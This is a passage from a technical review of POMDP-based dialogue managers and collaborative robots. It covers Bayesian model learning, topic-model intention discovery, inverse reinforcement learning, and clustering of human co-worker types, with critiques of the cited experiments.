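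The reward is 0.1 for carrying out the right command, −0.3 for a question and −0.9 for a wrong command, so a dialogue can earn at most 0.1. Planning with the true probabilities earned −0.25, slightly less than the −0.2 for asking one question and then carrying out the right command. Planning with a guess of 0.8 and no learning earned −4.20, the same as asking 14 questions, and a guess of 0.6 earned −4.55.

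Learning helped in every case. A chair that started from 0.6 with tied parameters improved faster than one that started from 0.8 without them. Png and colleagues infer that knowing which probabilities are alike helps more than knowing their values. That seems right for this test, but the simulation favours tying because the simulated user's speech has the pattern built into the chair's model. A real user might be easy to understand on one distinctive command and hard on another, and tying would then average the two.

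The chair also didn't finish learning. Png and Pineau had described an earlier version of this experiment as converging well to the "presumed optimal returns". By 2012, Png and colleagues had the known model's return for comparison, and they acknowledged that the learning chair's returns had not levelled off and that it was still doing much worse after 100 dialogues, which is a long time for a wheelchair user to put up with poor service.

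No people took part in any of the four experiments. Png and colleagues noted that a few seconds per action might be too slow for a real dialogue, but they expected faster computers to solve this. A more lasting difficulty, raised in Png's thesis, is that returns vary so much between dialogues that a study with real users might not collect enough dialogues to show whether the chair had learned anything.

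### Learning on a real robot

A decade later, Nguyen, Katt and colleagues (2023), in *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, tested the approach on physical robots working with people. They describe their work as the first to run Bayesian reinforcement learning directly on a robot with a partly hidden state. A robot with an arm hands tools to a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, which carries them to a person assembling something in another room. The unknown part of the model is how the person behaves.

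The designers of such a system know a lot already. They have a simulator that predicts how the robot moves, and the robot can measure its own position. Large tables of counts, or a single neural network for everything, can't represent this mixture of certainty and ignorance. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split the state into a robot part $s_r$ and a human part $s_h$, and split the transition model in the same way:

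$$T(s,a,s') = T_r(s_r,a,s'_r)\; T_h(s,a,s'_h)$$

They show that if the two factors are independent under the prior, they are also independent under the posterior, so the robot can learn each one separately. The robot keeps $T_r$ fixed, since the simulator already supplies it, and learns only $T_h$. They divide the observation model in the same way, but in the experiments with physical robots they assume that the whole observation model and the rewards are known.

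Neural networks replace the counts, so a hyperstate contains the physical state and the weights of a network that predicts what the person will do. To build the prior, the designers list the kinds of behaviour they consider possible, simulate each one with a robot that acts at random, and train one network on the data from each simulation. The robot then updates the networks with small gradient steps after each real observation. Because the networks use dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, these steps roughly approximate a Bayesian update.

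### Particle filtering and tree search

The robot represents its belief with particles, each of which is a complete hypothesis about the state and the network weights. After an action, it picks a particle at random, simulates the action and compares the simulated observation with the real one. If they match, it keeps the updated particle. Otherwise, it discards it. It repeats this until it has enough particles.

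Suppose the person needs three tools in an unknown order, and the robot has 600 particles spread evenly over the six possible orders. The robot arrives with all three tools, and the person takes the clamp. Particles for the four orders that start with another tool predict the wrong observation, so after the update the robot has about 300 particles for each of the two orders that start with the clamp. When the person takes the next tool, only one order remains.

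The robot chooses each action with Monte Carlo tree search. It draws a particle, simulates one possible future with it, records the return and repeats this 1,024 times, gradually spending more simulations on promising actions. The search therefore doesn't expand every branch, which the search in Png's dialogue managers would do if it couldn't prune. Each decision took about 2.5 seconds, which is less of a problem for a robot that fetches tools than for one that has to keep up a conversation.

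### The two tool-delivery tasks

In the first task, one person needed a clamp, sandpaper and a tape measure in an order the robot didn't know. The robot received a reward of 100 for each correct delivery and lost 1 for each time step, with a further penalty for fetching a tool. Nguyen and colleagues tested two orders and averaged the results over five runs of ten assemblies each.

On the first assembly, the robot collected all three tools before it delivered any, which is safe but keeps the person waiting. On the second, it fetched two tools, delivered them and went back for the third. From the third assembly on, it brought each tool as the person needed it and performed almost as well as a planner that knew the true model.

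Three assemblies is few, but exact Bayesian inference would have been faster. The robot can see which tools are left in its basket, so if it carries all three on the first assembly, it can see the order in which the person takes them. There are only six possible orders, so the robot should be able to identify the person's order before the second assembly begins. The delay probably comes from the networks, which only approximate the six behaviours and learn in small steps.

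In the second task, two people worked in separate rooms. Both needed the same tools in a known order, but one worked faster. The robot knew that each person's working time was 10, 20 or 30 and that the two times differed, which again left six possibilities. Each time step carried a penalty of 30 if the faster person was waiting and 10 if the slower one was. Within ten assemblies, the robot did as well as a planner that knew both speeds. It had learned to fetch two copies of a tool at once and deliver the first to the faster worker.

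Nguyen and colleagues then compared their method in simulation with reinforcement learning algorithms that don't use a prior. On the first task, DreamerV2, which learns its own model of the world, needed about 1,000 assemblies to match what the Bayesian robot achieved in five. On the second task, it needed 2,500 to match what the Bayesian robot achieved in ten. The difference mostly reflects the value of the prior. The Bayesian robot began with six trained networks, one of which already described the person it would meet, while the other algorithms had to learn from scratch that tools have an order.

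In a fairer test, the method did better than BADDr, the same group's earlier algorithm, after equal training on the same prior. BADDr uses a Bayes-adaptive POMDP with neural networks but doesn't separate the known parts from the unknown ones. Separating only the observation model worked just as well as separating everything, so on this task most of the gain came from not having to learn what the robot could already see, and little came from the movement simulator.

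Nguyen and colleagues also tried an inaccurate observation model in simulation. The robot's view of its own basket was correct 85% of the time, but they had trained its networks on data in which that view was correct only half the time. The robot still learned from far fewer assemblies than DreamerV2. Unlike the experiments with physical robots, this one had errors in the observation model as well as in the model of the person.

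The people in the laboratory followed an order or working speed the experimenters had chosen, and the robot's list of six possibilities always included the right one. The method needs a trained network for each possibility, and the list grows quickly, from six orders for three tools to 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. The list would not cover a person who needs the clamp twice or who changes the order from one assembly to the next. The gradient steps might let the networks adapt to such a person, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. *Belief-State Engine* recommends a Bayes-adaptive POMDP for language-model agents whose model is uncertain, but notes that none of its guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

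## Building the whole model from recorded dialogues

Png and colleagues' simulated wheelchair still performed badly after 100 dialogues, and few users would continue that long. It could have started with a better model if it had first learned from other people's dialogues. In *Building dialogue POMDPs from expert dialog*, Chinaei and Chaib-draa use noisy, unannotated recordings to learn every part of a dialogue POMDP except its list of actions. This includes the states, which the designers of the other dialogue managers had to list in advance.

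### Finding intentions in the transcripts

The states come from a hidden topic Markov model. An ordinary topic model looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "goal" and "referee" in sports reports. Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2011), in *Application of Hidden Topic Markov Model on Dialogues*, treat each dialogue as a document and each topic as something a user might want. The model assumes that a dialogue comes about like this:

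1. Each intention $z$ has its own distribution over words, $\beta_z$, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. Each dialogue has its own mixture of intentions, $\theta$, also drawn from a Dirichlet.
3. At the start of an utterance, the user switches to a new intention with probability $\varepsilon$, drawing it from $\theta$. Otherwise the old intention continues.
4. Every word in the utterance comes from the word distribution of that one intention.

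Only the words are visible, so Chinaei and Chaib-draa fit the model with expectation-maximization, treating the intentions as the hidden states.

In *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare* (Chinaei and Chaib-draa, 2014), they applied this to the SmartWheeler. Their data came from a later trial than the 263 phrases Atrash and Pineau used, with eight dialogues from healthy users and nine from elderly people of the kind the chair is meant for. Together these contain 2,853 utterances and 422 different words. The recogniser got 13.9% of words wrong for the healthy users and 18.5% for the others, far fewer than when students chose their own words. The model found 11 intentions, including these four:

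| Intention | Most likely words |
|---|---|
| Move forward a little | forward 18.0%, move 16.1%, little 11.4%, drive 8.1% |
| Turn right a little | right 20.9%, turn 17.1%, little 13.1%, bit 7.4% |
| Turn left a little | left 18.9%, turn 17.1%, little 13.8%, right 9.0% |
| Stop | stop 94.2%, stopp 2.2%, scott 0.7%, but 0.2% |

The last row shows an advantage of working from the recogniser's output. "Scott" is a mishearing of "stop" and appears in the same places, so the model groups it under the same intention without anyone labelling the error.

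The switching probability in step 3 lets the model use context. One user said "turn right", then "turn right a little", which the recogniser transcribed as "10 writer little". The chair asked the user to repeat the command. The only recognisable command word, "little", is about as likely under "turn left a little" as under "turn right a little", but the topic model still gave "turn right a little" a probability of 90%. Chinaei and Chaib-draa attribute this to the previous utterance. The next one probably helped too, since the model processes each dialogue in both directions. A chair in use can't do this because it doesn't yet have the later utterances.

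When the user in the same dialogue first said "turn right", the recogniser transcribed it correctly and the chair turned right. But the topic model labelled the command "turn right a little", with a probability of 60%, because it had no separate intention for a full turn. Chinaei and Chaib-draa say that there should ideally be 24 intentions, one for each command, but that many of these were too rare in the data to find. A chair limited to the 11 intentions in the model could not infer that its user wants to park.

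The method still needs some human judgement. Chinaei and Chaib-draa chose the number of intentions in their 2011 model by trial and error, then named each one by looking at its words. The naming can be uncertain. One SmartWheeler intention, whose most likely word is "top", is called "follow person" in the text of the 2014 paper and "follow wall" in its tables. Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018) learn how many hidden states a person has from data on the person's movements, instead of fixing the number in advance. A designer would still need to name the states before connecting them to commands.

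### Transitions and meta observations

To get the transition model, Chinaei and Chaib-draa label each utterance with its most probable intention and then count, as if somebody had written down the user's wishes. They add one to every count so that no transition has a probability of zero:

$$T(s,a,s') = \frac{\text{Count}(s,a,s') + 1}{\text{Count}(s,a) + K}$$

The paper gives $K$ as $|S|^2|A|$, which is 350 for a model with five states and 14 actions, but this can't be right as printed. If an action occurred 45 times in some state, the five probabilities would add up to 50/395, or about 0.13. They add up to 1 only if $K$ is the number of states, 5. The program may have rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the same result as setting $K$ to 5.

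Even with the right $K$, this formula gives every next state the same probability if the recordings never show an action in a given state. In this five-state model, one state stands for a successful dialogue and another for a failed one, so the planner would assign a 40% chance that an untried action ends the dialogue at once. The wheelchair model has 11 states and 24 actions, or 264 combinations, with only about 11 utterances per combination on average. Users repeat a few commands most of the time, so many combinations probably have none.

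The observations could simply be the words, but a POMDP with hundreds of words and all their combinations is too large to solve. Chinaei and Chaib-draa therefore reduce each utterance to a "meta observation", the intention that makes its words most likely:

$$o = \arg\max_z \prod_i \beta_z(w_i)$$

In their tourist-information data, this reduces 817 words to five observations, one per state. They estimate how often each observation occurs in each state by averaging the topic model's beliefs about the intention, so the dialogue manager still allows for utterances that suggest the wrong intention.

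Keeping only the most likely intention discards how close the alternatives were. Suppose "10" and "writer" are equally likely under every intention. The observation for "10 writer little" then depends on "little" alone, which has a probability of 13.8% for a left turn and 13.1% for a right turn. The chair would receive the observation "turn left a little", just as if the user had clearly said so. An observation model with a few grades of confidence for each intention would distinguish these cases, but it would need more possible observations.

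The averaging also can't measure how often the chair misunderstands people, because the topic model supplies both the observations and the beliefs about the state. If it confidently assigns the wrong intention, the observation and the belief match, so the error counts as a correct observation. The model can easily be overconfident because it multiplies the probabilities of all the words as if they were independent. One garbled request for a café contained 17 recognised words, including a "bus" the user hadn't mentioned. If each word favoured food by a factor of only two, the combined odds would be 131,072 to one. The topic model gave food, the correct intention, a probability of 1.000000.

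### Better than the human experts, in its own simulation

The tourist-information model comes from the SACTI-1 dialogues and has the same states, actions and final rewards as the model Png and colleagues later used to test their Bayes-adaptive planner. Chinaei and Chaib-draa trained it on 24, 48, 72 and 96 dialogues, solved it and simulated its conversations. Its rewards generally rose with more training data, but the model trained on 48 dialogues did worse than both the one trained on 24 and the human experts. The researchers suspect that expectation-maximization had settled on a poor local fit.

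They also trained one model at each of four noise levels, using 24 dialogues each time. The models earned more reward than the experts at every level except zero noise, and Chinaei and Chaib-draa conclude that their method is robust to recognition errors. But the comparison is uneven because the experts talked to real people through a noisy channel, while the POMDP received simulated meta observations. If these came from the POMDP's own learned model, that model was guaranteed to match the simulated user. In such a test, a model that overestimated recognition accuracy would get easier conversations and score higher.

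*Learning Observation Models for Dialogue POMDPs* (Chinaei, Chaib-draa and Lamontagne, 2012) reports a similar comparison for the wheelchair. Meta observations based on intentions led to significantly higher reward in simulation than observations based on keywords. This is plausible, since an intention is inferred from the whole utterance. A stricter test would run both versions on the same recorded speech and compare their beliefs with what the users wanted, labelled by hand for a few hundred utterances.

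### Inferring rewards from an expert's policy

In the tourist-information model, Chinaei and Chaib-draa set the rewards by hand at −1 for each turn, 50 for success and −50 for failure. They chose 50 because the longest successful dialogue had 50 turns, so no success would end with a negative total. This choice has little to do with how much tourists mind long conversations. The group had already started working on a replacement for hand-set rewards in a 2010 workshop poster, *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs* (Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-draa).

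*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) defines the general problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a POMDP. The learner is given an expert's behavior and every part of the POMDP except the reward function, including the transition and observation models. It has to find rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. The paper uses dialogue as an example. A designer can estimate transitions and observations from recorded conversations, but there is no straightforward way to determine how the rewards should balance success, failure and questions.

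A reward of zero for everything always fits the expert's behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. A learner therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the reward functions that fit. Choi and Kim choose one under which the expert does better than the alternatives by as much as possible, and add a penalty that favours rewards with many zeros.

To keep the number of unknowns small, they usually write the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

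$$R(s,a) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \phi_k(s,a)$$

For the two-direction chair, the features could be "asked a question", "made the right turn" and "made the wrong turn". A policy's expected return is then a weighted sum of how much of each feature it is expected to accumulate, with later steps discounted. Because this sum is linear in the weights, finding good weights is a routine optimization problem once the learner has a list of policies to compare.

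Finding the policies to compare is what makes the method slow. When the expert's behaviour comes as recorded dialogues, one of Choi and Kim's algorithms works like this:

1. Rebuild the expert's beliefs from the recorded actions and observations, using Bayes' rule.
2. Start a list of rivals with a random policy.
3. Find the weights that give the expert the largest total advantage over the rivals at the recorded beliefs. Where a rival does better than the expert, the shortfall counts double.
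4. Solve the POMDP with these weights and add the resulting policy to the list.
5. Stop if the new policy is worth about the same as the expert's. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Step 4 is necessary because the expert's policy can beat every rival on the list and still be worse than a policy that isn't on it. Checking whether the expert is optimal under a candidate reward requires knowing the optimal return, which means solving the POMDP. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also had to solve a POMDP for every reward function they sampled.

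#### How the margin picks a reward

Suppose the expert in the two-direction chair example asks until one direction leads by two and then turns. If only the reward for a question is unknown and the discount factor is 0.95, this behaviour is optimal for any reward between about −21 and +0.9. The margin rule compares the expert's policy with plans that take one different action and then return to that policy. The expert's total advantage over these plans grows steadily with the reward for a question, so the rule picks the top of the range, +0.9, which would mean that the user enjoys being asked.

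The penalty that favours zeros would, if strong enough, move the answer to exactly 0. The true value was −1. All three values reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly, so the choice between them comes from the rule and not from the data. (Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm for fully observed problems counts only the expert's advantage over the next-best action in each state. Choi and Kim count every alternative, because the advantage over the next-best action can be zero when several policies are optimal.)

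#### When the expert's policy is known

Sometimes the learner has the expert's complete policy, for example because engineers wrote a dialogue manager by hand without specifying rewards. Choi and Kim represent the policy as a finite-state controller, a diagram with an action at each node and an arrow to the next node for each observation. The expert who waits for a lead of two needs five nodes, one for each lead from two "lefts" to two "rights".

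The learner can check that no small change to the diagram would improve the policy, instead of solving a POMDP for each candidate reward. Each check is a linear constraint on the rewards. The number of changes can still be enormous. For the tiger problem, Choi and Kim's simplest method generates 375 altered policies, and the one that generates the fewest needs 39. For Heaven/Hell, a navigation problem with 20 states and 11 observations, the numbers are about 4.6 quadrillion and 3,260. The method with the fewest policies solved Heaven/Hell in about six seconds, and the others couldn't solve it.

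On four of the five test problems, the learned rewards led to a policy as good as the expert's. On the fifth, where a rover looks for valuable rocks, the learned policy and the expert's were equally good under the learned rewards. Under the true rewards, however, the learned policy's value was 13.42 lower, a gap larger than the reward of 10 for sampling a good rock. The expert's policy was optimal for the learned rewards, as the method requires, but it wasn't the only optimal policy.

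### Two shortcuts through the expert's beliefs

Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2012), in *An Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Domains*, also maximise the total advantage over rival policies, but they estimate the value of every policy using only the beliefs in the expert's recordings. Their algorithm, POMDP-IRL-BT (BT stands for belief transition), treats these beliefs as the states of a fully observed problem and approximates the probability of moving from one to another after each action.

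For the two-direction chair, the expert's belief in left can be 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97. If the chair asks when the belief is 0.85, the belief moves to 0.97 with a probability of 74.5% and back to 0.5 with a probability of 25.5%. With a table of these probabilities for every action, the algorithm can compute a policy's value by solving five equations with five unknowns, and it never has to plan over the whole range of beliefs.

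The gaps in the table are a problem because a rival can reach beliefs that the expert never has. Asking again at 0.97, for example, can lead to a belief of 0.995. Chinaei and Chaib-draa's other algorithm, PB-POMDP-IRL (PB stands for point-based), approximates the value of a new belief as a linear combination of the values at the expert's beliefs. A belief of 0.90, for example, is a mixture of 58% of 0.85 and 42% of 0.97, so the algorithm would combine the values at those two beliefs in the same proportions.

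This works well between beliefs that are close together. The value of an optimal policy never rises above a straight line drawn between its values at two beliefs, so the mixture can only overestimate it, and only slightly if the gap is small. But 0.995 lies outside the range of the expert's beliefs, so no average of them can produce it. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the rivals that behave most differently from the expert, and these matter if the expert is overcautious or never tries some useful question.

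Errors in the observation model also cause errors in the learned rewards. Suppose a chair's true accuracy is 85%, but the topic model estimates it at 95%. The expert who waits for a lead of two then seems to ask for confirmation of something nearly certain. This behaviour is compatible with a question penalty of up to 21 under the correct accuracy, but only up to about 3.5 under the wrong one, so a learner would rule out a user whose penalty is 10. The learner can't detect this mistake from the recordings, because it uses the wrong model to reconstruct what the expert believed.

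### What the wheelchair experiments recovered

Chinaei and Chaib-draa tested POMDP-IRL-BT on a healthcare dialogue POMDP estimated from real dialogues, and report that it learned a reward function that accounts for the expert's policy. They also applied both algorithms to SmartWheeler dialogues. In a simpler experiment in the 2014 paper, they treated the 11 learned intentions as visible and used Ng and Russell's algorithm. Under the learned rewards, the best action matched the expert's in all 11 states.

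Chinaei and Chaib-draa define the expert's policy as the model's optimal policy, which takes the matching action for each intention, such as stopping when the user wants to stop. It does not come from a caregiver or even from the chair's recorded dialogue manager. As in Atrash and Pineau's experiments, this tests whether the algorithm can recover behaviour that the designers already know. Chinaei and Chaib-draa planned to replace this policy with the choices of real caregivers.

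The learned rewards are about 1 for an action that suits the user's keyword and 0 for everything else, including asking the user to repeat the command. An expert who can see the user's intention never has to ask, so the expert's choices contain no information about what reward a question should get. With rewards like these in a POMDP, the chair would stop asking. On the two-direction chair, asking needs a reward of at least 0.17 on this scale to be better than guessing.

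The features cause another problem. The reward depends on the action and on the most likely word for each intention, so nine keywords and 24 actions give 216 features. The intentions "turn right a little" and "follow the right wall" share the keyword "right", so any given action must have the same reward in both states, and the two matching actions each get a reward close to 1. The algorithm still chose the correct action in each state, but with these features the difference can only come from the transition model. The chair therefore follows the wall because of what tends to happen afterwards, not because the user asked for it. Adding "wall" as a feature would be an easy fix.

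Real caregivers would provide better evidence about preferences, but their beliefs would be harder to reconstruct. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) separates problems where the learner sees only part of a demonstration from those where the expert sees only part of the situation. A caregiver who hears the user directly seldom needs to ask questions, like an oracle who knows what the user wants. A learner that assumes the caregiver heard only "10 writer little" would therefore conclude that the user hates questions. The SACTI-1 experts would make better demonstrators because they received only the corrupted text and had to decide for themselves when to ask.

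### Larger problems and fewer assumptions

A decade after Choi and Kim, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, made the computation much cheaper. Their algorithm handles tens of thousands of states, where earlier methods managed tens. Instead of maximising a margin, they look for a policy that accumulates the same amount of each feature as the expert. A turn taken at a belief of 0.97 adds 0.97 to the count of right turns and 0.03 to the count of wrong ones. Many policies can match these totals, so Djeumou and colleagues choose the one with the highest causal entropy:

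$$H = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \Pr(A_t \mid S_t)\right]$$

This measures how unpredictable the actions are, given the state. Maximising it makes the learner copy what the demonstrations support and assume as little as possible beyond that. That suits human experts, who make mistakes. The margin rule has to treat an expert's one careless turn as part of an optimal policy, whereas here that turn only changes the totals slightly.

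The saving comes from searching over policies with a fixed amount of memory instead of over all beliefs. A policy with no memory would choose actions based only on the latest observation, so the chair couldn't tell a first "left" from a second. Djeumou and colleagues add memory with a finite-state controller, which makes the problem larger but improves the policies. The optimization is still difficult, so they replace it with a linear approximation around the current solution, solve that, check the result and repeat. This leads to a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

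They also let the designer state rules in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time. For example, a rule could require a wheelchair to stay still after hearing "stop" until the user gives a new command. The learned policy must satisfy the rules with at least a chosen probability. The rules helped more when there were fewer demonstrations, probably because a few recorded dialogues may never show what an expert would do in an emergency.

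But the method takes the transition and observation models as given and reconstructs the expert's beliefs from them, as Choi and Kim do. A chair that learned its observation model from a topic model would pass on the same errors. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) continues this line of work. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drops the assumption of full access to the transition probabilities. Hussein, Begum and Petrik, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations*, avoid much of the difficulty by reducing the POMDP to a fully observed problem.

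Other recent work infers intentions from what an expert does instead of what a user says. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) divides recorded behaviour into segments without labels and learns a separate reward function for each. Its method predicted behaviour better than existing methods on several animal datasets. Applied to recordings of a caregiver driving the chair, it might distinguish turning right from following the right wall even when the words for them are nearly the same, because the caregiver would steer differently.

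## Learning rewards from demonstrated teamwork and teaching

Inverse reinforcement learning in a POMDP is slow because the learner has to reconstruct the expert's beliefs and solve a POMDP for every candidate reward function. Less is hidden when a person demonstrates a physical task with a partner, since an observer can see which screws are in place or whether a pupil has answered. Two research groups therefore learn rewards in a fully observable model and use a partially observable one only when the robot has to act.

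Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) observe in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* that people doing the same job tend to follow one of a few broad strategies. Their robot therefore learns a few types of co-worker in advance and only has to work out which type a new person is. They contrast this with Doshi and Roy's wheelchair, which learned a separate model of each user and, in their view, would need a very large amount of data to learn a good one.

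### Sorting people into types

In the first task, a person places three screws and a robot drills them. During training, 18 participants swapped roles with the robot to show how each wanted the drilling done. Each gave three demonstrations, in which human and robot actions alternated.

Each type has a table of probabilities for which action follows which. A variant of expectation-maximization fills in the tables, starting from random values. It assigns each sequence entirely to the type that makes it most probable, whereas Baum-Welch splits counts between hypotheses. It then recounts the transitions within each type and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

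Suppose one person wants all the screws placed before any drilling, which gives the sequence place, wait, place, wait, place, drill, wait, drill, wait, drill. Another wants each screw drilled as soon as it is placed, which gives place, drill, place, drill, place, drill. In the first sequence "wait" follows "place" two times out of three, and in the second it never does, so the two people end up in different types.

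The algorithm needs to know the number of types, so Nikolaidis and colleagues try every number from two to ten and score each result with the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = \log \Pr(\text{data}) - \tfrac{1}{2}K \log n$$

Here $K$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the number of data points. If there are seven actions (placing or drilling at each of three positions, plus waiting), each extra type adds 42 parameters. With 51 training sequences, an extra type is worth adding only if it makes each sequence about five times more probable on average.

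The algorithm found two types, which a human expert labelled "safe" and "efficient". They match the two patterns in the example. The search started at two types, so it could not have found that all the participants were alike. When the researchers left out one participant at a time, the algorithm's label for that person agreed with the expert's 96.5% of the time on average. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this agreement to the clear separation between the types in this data set.

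### A reward function for each type

For each type, the robot learns a reward function with the method that Abbeel and Ng (2004) introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. As in Choi and Kim's work, the reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi$, here features of the state such as the position of a box. The discounted totals that a policy accumulates are its feature expectations:

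$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The expected return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$ for weights $w$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return whatever the weights are. The learner estimates $\mu$ by averaging over the demonstrations and then tries to match it:

1. Start with a random policy and calculate its feature expectations.
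2. Find the mixture of the policies so far that comes closest to the demonstrators' feature expectations.
3. Use the remaining difference as the reward weights, so that a feature the mixture has too little of becomes more valuable.
4. Find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2, unless the difference is already small enough.

Step 4 takes much less computation than it does in Choi and Kim's method because the state is visible and the learner only has to solve an ordinary Markov decision process.

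Abbeel and Ng prove that the final mixture of policies performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's true rewards, as long as those rewards depend only on the chosen features. They don't claim to recover the rewards. But Nikolaidis and colleagues need a reward function for their planner. In 2014 they averaged the weights from the second half of the iterations, and in 2015 they kept the reward function of the policy with the largest share of the mixture.

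The guarantee doesn't cover either choice. Suppose half the people of one type want a box held high and half want it held low. The mixture matches the average demonstration by picking one of two policies at random at the start of each session. A robot using a single reward function might always hold the box high, which would dissatisfy the people who want it low.

### Hiding only the type

When the robot meets a new person, it plans with a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a POMDP whose state has a visible part $x$ and a hidden part $y$. The robot therefore needs a belief only about $y$. *Learning to Trust* (2025), which uses a MOMDP to represent the unknown reliability of someone giving advice, explains that this simplification helps most when the visible part is much larger than the hidden part.

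For the robot co-worker, $x$ is the progress of the task and $y$ is the person's type. After robot action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief becomes

$$b'(y') \propto O(s',a,o) \sum_{y} T_x(s,a,x')\, T_y(s,a,s')\, b(y)$$

where $s$ is the pair $(x,y)$, $T_x$ predicts the visible part and $T_y$ the type. If people never change type, each type's probability is simply multiplied by how well that type explains what just happened.

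The robot can form an initial belief about a new person's type from a few demonstrations by that person, or infer the type while they work together. Nikolaidis and colleagues demonstrated the second option with a robot that holds a large box while a person refinishes its two sides. Data from six people gave two types, people who refinish the left side first and people who refinish the right side first. The robot observes the position of the person's hand, and its observation model is a Gaussian distribution for each type, with means and variances that the researchers set manually.

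Suppose the means are 50 cm to the left and right of centre, with a standard deviation of 50 cm. A hand 25 cm to the right raises the belief in "right first" from 0.5 to 0.73, and the robot might reasonably wait. With a standard deviation of 25 cm, the same reading raises it to 0.98. Four successive readings from the same spot with the original standard deviation also raise it to 0.98, because the model treats each reading as independent evidence. In the demonstration, the person first moved right, the robot waited, and the person then went left and got the left side of the box. Whether a robot waits in such a case depends heavily on numbers, such as the standard deviation, that were not learned from data.

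### What the experiments with co-workers found

The policy for the drilling task earned about as much reward as one based on an expert's hand-coded model. Nikolaidis and colleagues also compared it with cross-training, an earlier method that learns an individual model by swapping roles with each person. The two did equally well when people placed the screws as they had in their demonstrations. As a simulated person placed screws at random more often, cross-training got worse but the type-based policy did not. Cross-training had learned only from the test person's demonstrations, while the type-based policy had also learned from everyone else of that type. But the random placements didn't change the simulated person's preference, so the test doesn't cover people who deviate because they want something different.

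A larger experiment followed in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, where Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues returned to refinishing a box. Fifteen people provided demonstrations, from which the algorithm found four types. With 726 visible box configurations, the model had 2,904 states, but the belief contained only four probabilities. Another 36 people then worked with the robot from four positions around the box, under three conditions:

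- they told the robot aloud how to move the box;
- the robot inferred their type, using types and rewards that an expert had written and adjusted by hand;
- the robot inferred their type, using learned types and rewards.

Everyone tried all three, in balanced orders. The researchers removed two people who left part of a survey blank and four others at random to keep the groups equal, which left 30.

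| Condition | Mean time to finish (s) | Standard deviation (s) | Mean human idle time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 107.4 | 33.0 | 89.8 |
| Expert's types and rewards | 111.4 | 8.9 | 92.9 |
| Learned types and rewards | 102.8 | 8.3 | 85.2 |

The differences in mean times were not statistically significant. In a later analysis by position, the learned policy was faster than spoken commands in two positions, but commands were faster in the far-left position, where a few simple movements were enough. Times varied much less with the learned policy, and Nikolaidis and colleagues consider this consistency valuable for factory scheduling.

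Unsurprisingly, participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it moved by itself than when it waited for commands. The comparison between the learned model and the expert's is more informative. Participants found the robot more responsive with the learned model (p = 0.01). Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this to the clustering, because the algorithm grouped people using the whole sequence of human and robot actions, while the expert used each person's final position. However, the two conditions also had different reward functions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the clustering from that of the rewards. It also didn't include a robot that treated everyone as a single type, which would have shown how much inferring the type helps.

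Some participants liked being able to stand still while the robot moved the box. Others preferred to be in control and complained of unnecessary movements. People who were quicker with spoken commands tended to prefer them (a correlation of −0.58 between time and preference).

### A person who fits no type

The belief always adds up to 1 over the known types, so the robot cannot conclude that a new person belongs to none of them. Suppose someone on the drilling task wants the first two screws placed and drilled together, and then the third. The sequence is place, wait, place, drill, wait, drill, place, drill. In the "safe" example, "place" never follows "drill", and in the "efficient" one, "wait" never follows "place". The published formula estimates probabilities from raw counts, so it gives this sequence a probability of zero under both types, and the belief is undefined.

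Adding one to every count, as Chinaei and Chaib-draa did, avoids the zeros. If the robot has seen ten demonstrations of each pattern, the new sequence is then 5.7 times more probable under "safe" than under "efficient". One demonstration of the new sequence gives a belief of 0.85 in "safe", and three give 0.995. The robot becomes almost certain of a type that describes the person badly, because the belief depends only on how the types compare. It could detect the problem by checking whether the sequence is improbable under every type, but the belief update doesn't do this.

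Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest, as future work, starting with the closest type and refining it for the individual during the interaction. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021) learns each person's preferences individually instead of assigning types. Each person demonstrates a short representative task, from which the robot learns how much that person minds movement, physical effort and mental effort. The robot then uses these preferences to predict the person's actions in a longer task, which was tested with a model aeroplane. *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021) keeps the types but finds them at two levels, the order of the main stages and the order of actions within each stage, so a new person can match one group in how they order the stages and another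 in how they order the actions. Data from 20 people assembling an IKEA bookcase were enough to predict a new user's actions accurately.

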